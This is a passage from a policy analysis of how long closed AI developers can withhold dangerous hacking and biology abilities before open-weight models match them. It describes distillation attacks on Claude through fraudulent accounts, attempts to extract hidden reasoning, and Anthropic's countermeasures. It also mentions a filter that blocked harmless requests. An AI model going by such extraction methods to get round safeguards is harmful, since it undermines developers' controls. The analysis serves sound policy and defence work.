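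OpenAI went further in September with GPT-6 Astra. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get Astra's full hacking abilities, while the version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests. OpenAI does not appear to have published how many flaws testers have found and fixed with Astra, so it is hard to judge how well they have used the time. K3.1 Pro's low score on ExploitGym suggests that they still had time in November.

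### Why biology needs longer than software

Software defenders can use a few months well because, once a maintainer has written a patch, millions of users can install it within days. The industry usually keeps a newly discovered flaw private for 90 days while the maintainer repairs it, which fits within a four-month lag. Judging by the Glasswing figures, four months seems to be enough for companies with their own engineers but too short for volunteers with hundreds of reports to check. Defenders can also spend the time on measures that don't depend on any single patch, such as stronger login checks and better records of network activity, which help them detect intruders.

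In biology, defenders have to develop, test, manufacture and distribute physical products. Even the unusually fast effort against COVID-19 took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 to Britain's authorisation of a fully tested vaccine that December, and most people waited longer for a dose. Scientists in that case were working on a known virus, but before an attack they may not know which pathogen to prepare for.

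Toner therefore suggests measures that work against many pathogens, though she notes that she is not an expert. Governments could stockpile protective equipment and require DNA synthesis companies to screen orders, and they might make real progress on both within seven months. Her other suggestions, such as a universal flu vaccine and a wider network for detecting outbreaks, would take much longer. If a defence takes two years to build, a four-month window covers a sixth of that time and a seven-month window less than a third.

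A better model may not help defenders as much in biology either. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable system for predicting proteins may struggle to find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker system. They conclude that governments should respond early to abilities that heavily favour attackers and prepare ways to restrict their spread.

Astral Codex Ten argues that there is less cause for worry, because AI will make biological attacks twice as deadly before it makes them a thousand times as deadly. The attacks by non-state groups that Wikipedia lists have a median death toll of zero, so the blog expects a small AI-assisted attack to alarm governments into acting before a large one happens. It acknowledges that a small attack might not come first, since such attacks are rare and AI improves quickly. A ban passed after the first attack would also leave existing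 copies of open-weight models in circulation.

Voluntary rules can be made quickly. On 2 June 2026, eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, President Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. It gave the Treasury 30 days to set up a clearinghouse through which AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure could coordinate finding flaws and distributing patches. It also gave officials 60 days to design a framework for reviewing new models, and they presented one to the industry on 4 August. Laws that bind companies usually take longer than any of the windows discussed here.

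### Arrangements that stop at closed models

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lets developers volunteer a model for assessment of its hacking abilities. If the head of the National Security Agency designates the model a "covered frontier model", the government can have access to it for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners, whom the government and the developer choose together. The order rules out compulsory licensing and does not distinguish between open and closed models.

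The August framework does make that distinction. People who described it to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) said it defines a covered model as closed, state-of-the-art and a risk to national security, and expressly leaves released open models unrestricted. They also said it doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported the same exemption. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) later confirmed that the White House had not published the framework, and its text remains unavailable.

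As reported, the exemption covers open models from any country, so it would apply to OpenAI's gpt-oss as well as Kimi K3.1 Pro, although some people describe it as an exemption for Chinese models. Officials told companies at the August meeting that they might extend the framework to open-weight models, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*.

For a closed model well above the floor, the exemption does little harm. A 30-day review is shorter than any recent estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking, so attackers can't get the same ability from one during the review. The exemption matters more when an open-weight model is about to raise the floor, because nobody has to warn defenders. Governments can still test such a model early, as the British and American institutes did with K3 before Moonshot was due to publish its weights.

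The review also uses up part of the window. If the lag is four months and the government takes its full 30 days before other partners get access, a rural hospital or a local bank loses a quarter of its time to prepare. Officials have encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible, which delays preparation further. A commentary on the legal website Lawfare objects that focusing on deployment misses some of the most serious risks, which may come from how companies use their models internally.

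On 29 September six American companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord with the White House on internal controls and outside auditors. Neither Mistral nor any Chinese developer signed. As reported, the signatories promised to check their own conduct but set no period for withholding anything, so the accord has no *d* in the formula. Its auditors could help with a later deployment agreement, since each company would want proof that the others were complying.

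### Amodei's limit on a slowdown

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that any slowdown in development by companies in democracies is "limited by the lead that US companies have over authoritarian regimes". If they slow down by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will overtake them.

This resembles min(*d*, *L*), but pausing development and withholding a finished model affect the lead differently. Suppose closed developers are six months ahead. If they withhold a finished model for four months while continuing their research, they are still six months ahead on the next one. If they stop research for four months while open-weight developers continue at the same pace, the lead shrinks to two months, which leaves only two months to prepare for the next dangerous ability. Developers can withhold every new model this way, but after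 a pause they have to rebuild the lead before they can pause for that long again.

Amodei also measures a different lead, that of American companies over Chinese ones, whether or not they publish their weights. Alibaba's closed Qwen4-Max would therefore count towards his limit, but Mistral Large 4 would not.

Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could slow down. Nobody had a clear answer, and the policies she looked at implied that a larger lead was always better. She argues that China's electricity, talent and data would not let it turn an American slowdown into an important advantage, mainly because it lacks advanced chips. Developers who want to use part of their lead to slow down should say in advance how much, because otherwise they can always postpone the slowdown until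 the lead is bigger.

### Expiry dates tied to the floor

Developers can agree to withhold an ability for "twelve months, or until an open-weight model matches the ability, whichever comes first". The restriction then lasts min(12, *L*) months, where *L* is the open-weight lag in months. Developers don't need to guess the lag in advance, and they don't lose customers by withholding an ability that an open-weight model already has. A fixed period of three months is simpler, but it would have ended two months before the Mythos window closed.

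It is hard to decide when an open-weight model has matched a restricted ability. In July, K3 could complete a simulated network attack but could not take full control of a target in any of the ExploitBench tests. An agreement based on a single hacking score would have lifted the restrictions on all hacking abilities or on none. An agreement should therefore list abilities separately and name a test for each. The tests should be private, so that the answers are less likely to be in a model's training data. AISI and CAISI already run such tests on both open- and closed-weight models. An open-weight model should count as a match only once its weights are available for download, because a developer may announce a model and publish it late or not at all.

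Signatories would have an incentive to end the restriction early. A company could exaggerate a Chinese model's scores, or publish a strong open-weight model of its own to release itself from its promise. Letting an outside tester decide when the restriction ends deals with the exaggeration. To stop companies from releasing themselves, the agreement would have to bar members from publishing weights with the listed abilities while it is in force.

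When the restriction ends, the developer of a closed model can stop refusing requests and still monitor accounts and ban customers who attack someone. Ending refusals would help honest security firms. For biological abilities, an automatic end is riskier, because some novices who are refused may not switch to a downloaded model. Developers could agree to review those restrictions when the strongest open-weight model reaches the same abilities, and to lift them only if the evidence supports it.

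Defenders also need access well before the lead ends. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations and developers would probably need the most advanced security tools, when about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview or had been offered it. If the expected lag is four months, an agreement could give the makers of widely used software access in the first week and every verified security team access by the end of the second month. A hospital that gets access in the fourth month has almost no time to fix vulnerabilities before attackers can download a model with the same ability.

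## How closed releases help open-weight developers catch up

Open-weight developers learn from closed releases, so a closed developer that releases later may also delay the open-weight model that would match its own. The arithmetic so far leaves out this effect because it treats the lag as something closed developers cannot change. Critics who call agreements futile make the same assumption when they say the floor rises at the same speed whatever closed developers do.

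An open-weight model takes *L* months to match an ability that closed developers release at once. If they agree to withhold the ability for *d* months, and each month of withholding delays the followers by a fraction *k* of a month, the open-weight model arrives after *L* + *kd* months. With *L* = 6 and *d* = 12, the public goes without the ability for the periods below.

| Share passed on (*k*) | Months without public access | Longest agreement that would last its full term |
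|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 months |
| 0.25 | 9 | 8 months |
| 0.5 | 12 | 12 months |

The last column is *L* / (1 − *k*). Critics of agreements assume the top row. Whether they are right depends on what followers get from closed developers and how much of that a delay would cut off.

### Distillation from public services

Closed developers teach their models many skills by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and learns from the attempts that succeed. This takes a lot of computing power. American firms now use more than half of their computing power on such techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. An open-weight developer can skip most of the failed attempts by training on a stronger model's finished answers.

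DeepSeek showed how well distillation can work by training a small model on 800,000 examples from its most powerful one. The small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%. Because the examples came from DeepSeek's own model, the experiment doesn't measure how much anyone has gained from American models.

Chinese developers seem to have tried hard to collect answers from American models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic alleged that three of them had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. The developers mostly sought coding, reasoning and tool-use skills. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers to produce the scores needed for reinforcement learning.

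Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is the most direct evidence that followers benefit from new closed releases, since MiniMax would have had no reason to switch if the older model had been just as useful.

By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages in five months, and attributed 151 million of them to Alibaba.

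Anthropic competes with these companies and wants Congress to act against them, and outsiders cannot check the account data behind its claims. Separately, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents and found that firms and universities commonly use American models to build training data, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Chinese officials told their American counterparts in July that distillation is a standard technique. The technique is generally legal, though Anthropic's terms forbid what it says these firms did.

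Not every Chinese developer distills other companies' models. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, written after its author visited most of the leading Chinese labs, objects to accusing the whole country of what three labs allegedly did. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his company's AI division from distilling anyone else's models.

A developer that never uses Claude can still benefit from it indirectly. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that once one Chinese developer's model has acquired an American model's skills, others can freely distil that model. If its weights are public, no one can stop this by banning accounts.

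Western open-weight developers are less able to catch up through distillation. According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, they have no lawful way to train on the output of American frontier models. Sequoia thinks distillation explains a meaningful part, but not all, of China's advantage over American open models. OpenAI is an exception because it can use its own closed models to train an open one such as gpt-oss, even if it doesn't release the closed models.

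### Methods, training data and research help

In a December 2026 analysis in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, the author describes distillation as part of a wider habit of fast following, which means staying close behind a leader and using what the leader has already worked out. The author compares this to cycling behind another rider to face less wind.

Methods spread through company blog posts, researchers changing jobs, and conversations at parties in San Francisco. Sometimes a release alone is enough to help other developers, because it proves that something can be done. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* reports that DeepSeek was considering nuclear fusion and air taxis before ChatGPT led DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, to bet on language models. The newsletter also describes a regular pattern in which OpenAI or Anthropic launches a model with new features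 and Chinese equivalents follow four to six months later.

Delaying a release hides a method only if the developer also keeps quiet about the method. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it refused to sell the model but publicly revealed that a language model could build sophisticated attacks without help.

Trailing developers can also buy the training material that leading labs used. Reinforcement learning needs environments, which are simulated workplaces or programs where a model practises and is scored. ChinaTalk reports that leading American labs pay a premium for the newest environments and data, which suppliers often sell more widely and far more cheaply some months later. A lab that waits can therefore get the same training and spend the savings on other things. Withholding the finished model would not prevent this, because suppliers could still sell the environments.

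Closed models can also work as research assistants. A programmer at an open-weight developer might use Claude to write training software or find a bug in an experiment. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists this kind of help among the sources of Chinese progress, alongside distillation, smuggled chips and espionage. It looks like ordinary paid use, so filters that search for mass copying would probably miss it. Delaying a release would deprive followers of the newest assistant, but they could keep using the previous one.

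### Chips and theft

A developer needs chips both to train its own models and to learn from the answers of another developer's model. China's developers have far fewer chips than America's, and many of theirs are American. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two-thirds of Chinese AI computing power by the end of 2027. In 2026 Chinese firms bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fall just under the export limits. Smugglers have brought in others, but the largest source is chips rented abroad. In 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on rented servers there.

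American officials say the strongest open-weight models relied on banned chips. CFR's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* reports that the White House has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* reports a similar claim about DeepSeek V4 and smuggled Nvidia chips. Access to these chips doesn't depend on when OpenAI or Anthropic releases a model, so export controls may lengthen the lag, but a deployment agreement does not affect the chip supply.

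CNAS notes that when a follower distills an American company's model, that company's computers produce the training data, which leaves the follower's own chips free for other work. So if closed developers withhold a model, followers either do without its answers or use more of their scarce computing power to find them.

Theft could remove the whole lead at once. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if a rival state can steal weights or research secrets, and cites a RAND finding that leading labs are not on track to secure themselves against state attackers. A model kept private for a year is a target for that whole year. A government that stole a model might not publish it, though, so theft would mainly affect the balance between states. It would raise the floor only if somebody put the weights online.

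### Estimates of the lag without this help

ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind without fast following. It bases the second estimate mainly on work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, and describes IFP's method.

America's top labs have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese labs, counting what the Chinese labs rent abroad. IFP calculated from the past relation between computing power and capability that this should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated from the few available experiments, including DeepSeek's work on distilling R1, that distillation shortens that lead by about 6.5 months. 80,000 Hours compares this effect to giving Chinese companies four times as many chips.

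Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft told Hindustan Times that the gap could almost double without distillation. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) describes a Chinese strategy of keeping the gap to one or two years instead of four or five.

| Estimate | Lag with help | Lag without it | Help removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 6–7 months | 13–14 months | All fast following |
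| IFP | About 6.5 months | About 13 months | Distillation |
| Khan | 3–6 months | Almost double | Distillation |
| Astral Codex Ten | 1–2 years | 4–5 years | Smuggled chips and stolen advances |

The estimates in the top three rows don't independently confirm one another, because ChinaTalk uses IFP's work. Astral Codex Ten's figures deserve less weight because the lag measured since then is much shorter than a year.

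IFP's result is sensitive to the ratio it starts from. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so a 13-month lead works out at 3.25 months per doubling. Distillation's 6.5 months then equals two doublings, which is where the comparison with four times the chips comes from. Parrack puts America's overall advantage at nine to one, which would give a lead of about ten months at the same rate. He also estimates that one leading American lab has only about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart. That would give a lead of just under six months, roughly the gap Chinese labs already face, so computing power alone would account for the gap without distillation.

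The right ratio depends partly on how much labs in the same country share what they learn. If Chinese developers can build on each other's published weights, the national total matters more than one lab's share. Converting the ratio into months is also uncertain. Astral Codex Ten equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, while IFP's rate would give about 11 months.

These people also compare Chinese models with American ones, rather than open-weight models with closed ones. Epoch AI found an average Chinese lag of seven months, with a range of four to 14, but it estimated the open-weight lag for early 2026 at four months. The two figures cover different periods, so they can't be subtracted from each other. Some Chinese models, such as Qwen4-Max, are already closed, and Anthropic's *2028* (2026) claims that Chinese labs are starting to keep their best models to themselves. If so,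 the floor could fall further behind even while China as a whole keeps pace.

ChinaTalk suggests adding about two months to the measured American lead to account for the time American models spend inside the company before release, since Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

### How much of a delay would pass on

These estimates suggest an upper limit on *k*, though not its value. If fast following saves followers about seven months in total, withholding can set them back by at most about seven months, because beyond that they are relying entirely on their own work. *k* could therefore be at most 7 ÷ 12, or about 0.58, over a twelve-month agreement, and about 0.29 over a two-year agreement.

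Within that limit, a short delay might set open-weight developers back by almost as much. ChinaTalk gives the example of American labs holding back each model for an extra six months. If distillation and similar techniques are worth about six months to Chinese labs, those labs would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from, and the balance between the two countries' labs might hardly change, which would mean a *k* close to 1.

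This is probably too generous, because followers would still have chips, bought data, published research and every closed model already on sale. The example also assumes that closed developers withhold whole models, which most don't. Anthropic sells Fable to everyone but blocks certain hacking requests, so followers can still collect its answers to ordinary programming questions. As ChinaTalk points out, building an attack is just coding aimed at someone else's system.

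Anthropic never offered Mythos Preview to the public, yet Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 nearly matched it on one hacking test after about five months. Britain's AI Security Institute had measured a lag of four to seven months for models on general sale, so the restriction did not obviously slow Z.ai down. But the public version, Fable, had gone on sale in June, and Anthropic says that Z.ai tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Z.ai did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Nobody can tell how long GLM-5.3 would have taken if Anthropic had also held back Fable, or whether it would have come sooner if Anthropic had sold Mythos Preview to the public.

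It therefore seems safer to assume a low *k*, perhaps 0.1 or 0.2, for an agreement that blocks a few abilities. With *L* = 6 and *d* = 12, that adds one or two months to the window. A value near 0.5 is plausible only if closed developers withhold entire models, which is also the most expensive option.

The formula also requires a forecast, because all the measured lags are from the past. *L* is the time the follower will take to reach the leader's present level, which scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* calls the forward-looking gap. It will differ from past lags if either side speeds up.

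### Why followers might catch up anyway

Much of China's AI progress does not come from American models. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the field's main conference, although many work outside China. Chinese labs are especially good at efficiency. DeepSeek, for instance, invented a widely admired way to reduce the memory a model needs while it runs. ChinaTalk replies that American labs can run more experiments and have produced more innovations overall, and that Chinese discoveries also help American labs.

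Followers also benefit from general progress, which reduces the computing power needed to reach any given level of ability. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the highest estimate of how fast that requirement falls. If the requirement fell 60-fold a year, a developer with a sixteenth of the leader's chips could match an existing model in about eight months. At a threefold rate, the same developer would need two and a half years. One commenter on the post considered 60 too high and three too low. Some of the measured fall probably comes from distillation itself, so none of these rates is a clean measure of how fast followers could progress alone.

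China's supply of chips could grow too, though its own factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Blablová and Rahman (2025), in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, found that Chinese chips were improving relative to Western ones on several measures but major bottlenecks remained. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027, though Anthropic has a stake in that argument because it has long campaigned for export controls. It also claims that tighter controls on chips and distillation together could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.

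Restraint could even make followers more capable in the long run. Zhang Yiming reportedly told ByteDance's staff that distillation would at best let them keep closing the gap, and that they would struggle to overtake Claude by copying it. Liang Wenfeng warned in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it learned to be original. If American companies cut off access to their models' answers, labs that now copy might invest more in their own research. Then *k* could be high for the first year of an agreement and lower afterwards. This is speculative, and a lab that is short of chips may be unable to make the change.

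### Measures against distillation

Closed developers can make copying harder without withholding anything from honest customers. By February 2026 Anthropic was using classifiers to detect mass extraction and had tightened checks on the types of account that distillers most often abused. It also shared technical evidence with other labs and cloud companies. According to Fudan University, Bloomberg reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

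Banning accounts had limited effect. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, but resellers there buy access through foreign accounts and replace any that Anthropic closes. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. According to ASIS International, a US House committee found that Chinese users kept access through such intermediaries after American labs tightened their controls.

In the autumn Anthropic concentrated on protecting the text of Claude's reasoning, the most useful material for distillation. According to KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques*, the company now stops older models with weaker protections from reading reasoning produced by newer ones. It also stops new API accounts from altering certain earlier parts of a conversation. Two classifiers block attempts to make Claude reveal its reasoning, and since 24 September Anthropic has charged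 for some blocked requests so that repeated attempts cost money.

Anthropic claims that distillers now extract 90 to 99% fewer reasoning tokens, and that its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than one request in a thousand. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. These are the companies' own measurements. KultureGeek adds that distillers may have moved to another provider, so a fall on Anthropic's platform does not show that they have given up.

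Even if the 180 million messages that Anthropic counted in its September report had been cut by 90%, 18 million would have remained, slightly more than the total that alarmed the company in February.

Hidden reasoning is also only part of what a distiller wants. ChinaTalk cites research in which a model learned to reconstruct plausible reasoning from a question, its answer and a short summary, and training on the results improved other models dramatically. When Claude works as a coding agent, the customer has to see which files it edits and which tests it runs, because those actions usually happen on the customer's machine. A follower can copy the actions, run the tests to check the code and continue with its own reinforcement learning. Most of the alleged extraction involved coding, which is also the skill closest to hacking.

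Hindustan Times estimates that these measures might cost Anthropic 5 to 7% of its revenue. On annualised revenue of $65 billion, that would be $3.3 to $4.6 billion, several times the $650 million in the earlier hypothetical example of a narrow block on dangerous requests. Anthropic accepts this partly because copying also threatens its business. A developer may therefore keep up these defences for commercial reasons when it would not keep up a costly delay.

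Restricting a model to vetted customers also protects it from distillation, because a few hundred known organisations cannot easily hide millions of suspicious requests. An agreement on staged access therefore has some advantage over one that only adds filters to a public product, until general release gives distillers access to the model.

It is too early to see an effect on the floor. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3.1 Pro on 24 October, less than two weeks after Anthropic announced its results, so it had probably gathered most of its training data before the new defences took hold. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November that the lag could grow to as much as nine months. Washington had also made it harder for Chinese firms to rent chips abroad, and Z.ai had reportedly postponed releases for that reason. If the next open-weight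 models arrive late, it will be hard to tell how much of the delay came from reduced access to closed models' answers and how much from the chip restrictions.

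## When an agreement to withhold does more harm than good

If withholding a model also slows the open-weight developers who learn from it, an agreement among closed developers gains more time than the lag alone suggests. It can still fail, and critics who call such agreements futile, unworkable or dangerous are describing different failures.

### Ineffective, unstable and self-defeating agreements

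Suppose closed developers agree not to help the public break into hospital networks. The agreement is ineffective if attackers download an open-weight model with the same ability and hospitals suffer as many attacks as before. It is unstable if one developer starts selling the ability, the others lose customers to it, and soon they all abandon the agreement. It is self-defeating if the members keep their promise and hospitals suffer more attacks than they would have without the agreement, perhaps because users have moved to models that nobody monitors.

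Each failure calls for a different response. Members can let an ineffective agreement lapse. An unstable one may be worth saving with inspections or penalties. But penalties make a self-defeating agreement worse, because the harm comes from members complying with it.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit calls a theory collectively self-defeating if, when everyone successfully follows it, they achieve the aims it gives them less well than if nobody had. His main example is self-interest, since two people who each do what is best for themselves can both end up worse off. Everyone follows the theory in Parfit's cases, but a deployment agreement can also be self-defeating because of what non-signatories do, so it might backfire with three members and succeed with ten.

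The economist Scott Barrett has studied the problem of outsiders in environmental treaties since the 1990s. No world government can force a country to sign, so he argued that a treaty must be self-enforcing, meaning no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In his best-known model, a treaty attracts many members only when cooperation adds little to what countries would do anyway.

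Outsiders can also undo some of what members achieve. When members limit carbon emissions, factories may move to countries outside the treaty. Members' lower demand also makes oil and coal cheaper, so outsiders burn more. Economists call this leakage and usually estimate that it cancels only part of the reduction. Users can similarly move to open-weight models when members of an AI agreement withhold theirs. But while a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it is emitted, a user may do more damage with an unguarded model, so an AI agreement can backfire even if most users do not switch.

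### The condition for backfiring

Suppose *N* people use a closed model and each causes an average harm of *h*. When developers withhold it, a share *s* of these people switch to an open-weight model, where each causes harm *H*, and the rest do without. Total harm is *N* × *h* if there is no agreement and *s* × *N* × *H* if there is one. The agreement backfires when the second figure is larger, which means when

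*s* > *h* / *H*

If *H* is four times *h*, the threshold is 25%. For example, if 1,000 users each cause one unit of harm, the agreement removes 1,000 units, but 250 users who switch and cause four units each add 1,000 units back.

The open-weight model may also be the less harmful one. If the withheld ability is far above the floor, people who switch can do less damage than before, so *H* is smaller than *h* and the threshold is above 100%. Even if everyone switched, the agreement would not do more harm than good. Displacement is mainly a danger when an agreement covers abilities near the floor, or withholds whole models and so sends people's other work to less guarded ones.

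The condition leaves out several things that can change the answer.

People who don't switch may use an older closed model instead of going without. If each of them causes harm *g*, the agreement prevents less harm, and the threshold becomes (*h* − *g*) / (*H* − *g*). With *H* still four times *h*, and *g* half of *h*, the threshold falls from 25% to about 14%. The same formula applies to the earlier chatbot example, in which a safeguard did net harm if it drove away more than one user in eight.

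Some people who switch never come back. Suppose an agreement lasts three months, half of those who switch stay with the open-weight model afterwards, and we count harm over a full year. If *H* is four times *h*, the threshold drops to about 12%.

The average switching rate can also differ from the rate among users who cause harm. Suppose ten of the 1,000 users are criminals who cause all the harm, and five of them and 45 of the honest users move to the open-weight model. Only 5% of users have switched, but half of the criminals have, which is twice the 25% threshold. Data on ordinary customers could therefore make an agreement look safe when it isn't.

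The condition also ignores what honest users lose, what defenders do with the extra time, and any effect on how fast open-weight models improve.

### The strongest case that restraint backfires

Besides displacing users, restraint could let the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic gave this reason in 2026 when it stopped promising to pause alone. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) adds that a careful developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research, which could leave the world less safe.

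When Anthropic announced the change in February, it gave three reasons why its old promises had become hard to keep. Its tests could no longer show that its models were safe, but they could not show that they were dangerous either. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. And some of the safeguards it would eventually need were beyond any single company. RAND, an American research organisation, considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible". A company that paused until it had such security might wait for years.

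Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic, adds two arguments in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). One is that a lone pause would probably fail as a warning. Anthropic switched on stricter protections against biological weapons in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks people would see a pause in these circumstances as a false alarm. He also believes some companies not far behind the frontier would treat it as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

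Karnofsky also argues that promising to pause biases how developers assess danger. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a certain threshold could have forced Anthropic to stop development, at great cost. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities. He does not think the company made unreasonable judgements, but he disliked the incentive. Such a promise could defeat its own aim even if no users switched to another model, because developers would become less willing to find out what their models can do. An agreement tied to test results would give every member the same incentive, unless outsiders ran the tests.

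These arguments about one developer acting alone also apply to an agreement among closed developers, because it leaves out the publishers of open weights. The agreement keeps its members from falling behind one another, but if they all hold back, the publishers outside it determine how fast the field advances.

The strength of this objection depends on what the members give up. Anthropic's argument is strongest against a pause in development, because a pause uses up the lead. A company that only withholds a finished ability can keep selling everything else, as Anthropic did when it restricted Mythos Preview. The argument about distorted testing applies to both kinds of restraint.

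Williams and Freund accept that the collective action problem is real and that admitting it is better than keeping a promise nobody will honour. But they argue that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They add that an actual pause would have been a credible sign that the company thought the danger was serious, and might have prompted others to act. Karnofsky allows that a lone pause to sound the alarm could one day be the best option, but he objects to promising it in advance.

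Later in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each slowed some of their training without a binding agreement, and both still launched flagship models in November that were well ahead of the best open-weight model on general tests. These slowdowns lasted weeks or months, so they are weak evidence of how far a year-long pause would set a company back.

### What users did when Fable 5 disappeared

The best evidence on displacement comes from the export-control order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026. Anthropic launched the model on 9 June and disabled it for every customer three days later because the order barred foreign nationals from using it. Anthropic told customers that its other models would not be affected (quoted in Willison 2026, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*). According to AI Central's *Grounded*, software that tried to reach Fable got an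 error message pointing to Claude Opus 4.8, an older closed model. Fable returned on 1 July.

Z.ai launched GLM-5.2 the day after the shutdown, according to *Anthropic's AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026), but the weights may have followed a few days later. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unofficial study of OpenRouter traffic, gives 17 June as the date the weights became available to download and includes weekly figures.

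| Week in June 2026 | All tokens (trillions) | Anthropic | Z.ai | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8 (before Fable 5) | 24 | 19.1% | 0% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| 9–15 (Fable 5 available until the 12th) | 29 | 20.7% | 0% | 24.5% | 2.9% |
| 16–22 (GLM-5.2 on sale) | 32 | 17.7% | 4.7% | 25.3% | 4.3% |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 6.7% | 22.1% | 4.5% |

*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that GLM took most of the share that Anthropic lost. The figures support this only weakly. Anthropic's weekly traffic fell by 0.32 trillion tokens, from 5.95 trillion in the week of Fable's launch to 5.63 trillion in the last week of June, when Z.ai handled about 2.1 trillion. Even if every token Anthropic lost went to Z.ai, that would explain only about 15% of Z.ai's traffic. The rest came from other developers' customers or from new work.

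On a harsher calculation, if Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share of a growing market, it would have handled about 6.6 trillion tokens, one trillion more than it did. That 15% shortfall covers all of Anthropic's traffic, whereas the *s* in the condition is the share of Fable's users who switched to an open-weight model. Because Fable accounted for only part of Anthropic's traffic, *s* could be well above 15%. It could also be far lower, because GLM-5.2 would have won customers even if Fable had stayed on sale, and some of those who left Anthropic chose OpenAI. The study's data are also flawed. Its weekly table lists no traffic for Z.ai before GLM-5.2, although its daily figures show an older GLM model handling about 63 billion tokens a day, or roughly 1.5% of the total.

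Anthropic looks better when compared with the week before Fable's launch. At the end of June, with only its older models on sale, it handled about a fifth more tokens than in that week. Many customers evidently kept using those models.

A second source of data is Vercel, whose gateway passes businesses' requests to different models. In Fable's first four days, the gateway sent it 22 requests for every 100 it sent to Opus 4.8, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports that when Fable came back, its daily volume returned almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it in July had not used it before.

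Vercel is comparing four days with a month, so this figure is possible even if none of the original users left. If 100 teams tried Fable in June and all of them returned, 900 newcomers in July would produce it. But total volume did not rise, so unless the newcomers did very little with Fable, the original teams must have sent it less work than before.

They may have moved to an open-weight model or stayed with Opus 4.8, or they may have found that Fable had got worse. Fable returned with a new filter that blocked more requests, some of them harmless. IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid* reports that Fable's debugging score in coding tests run by BridgeMind fell from 86.2 to 25.9. Nobody has independently verified that result.

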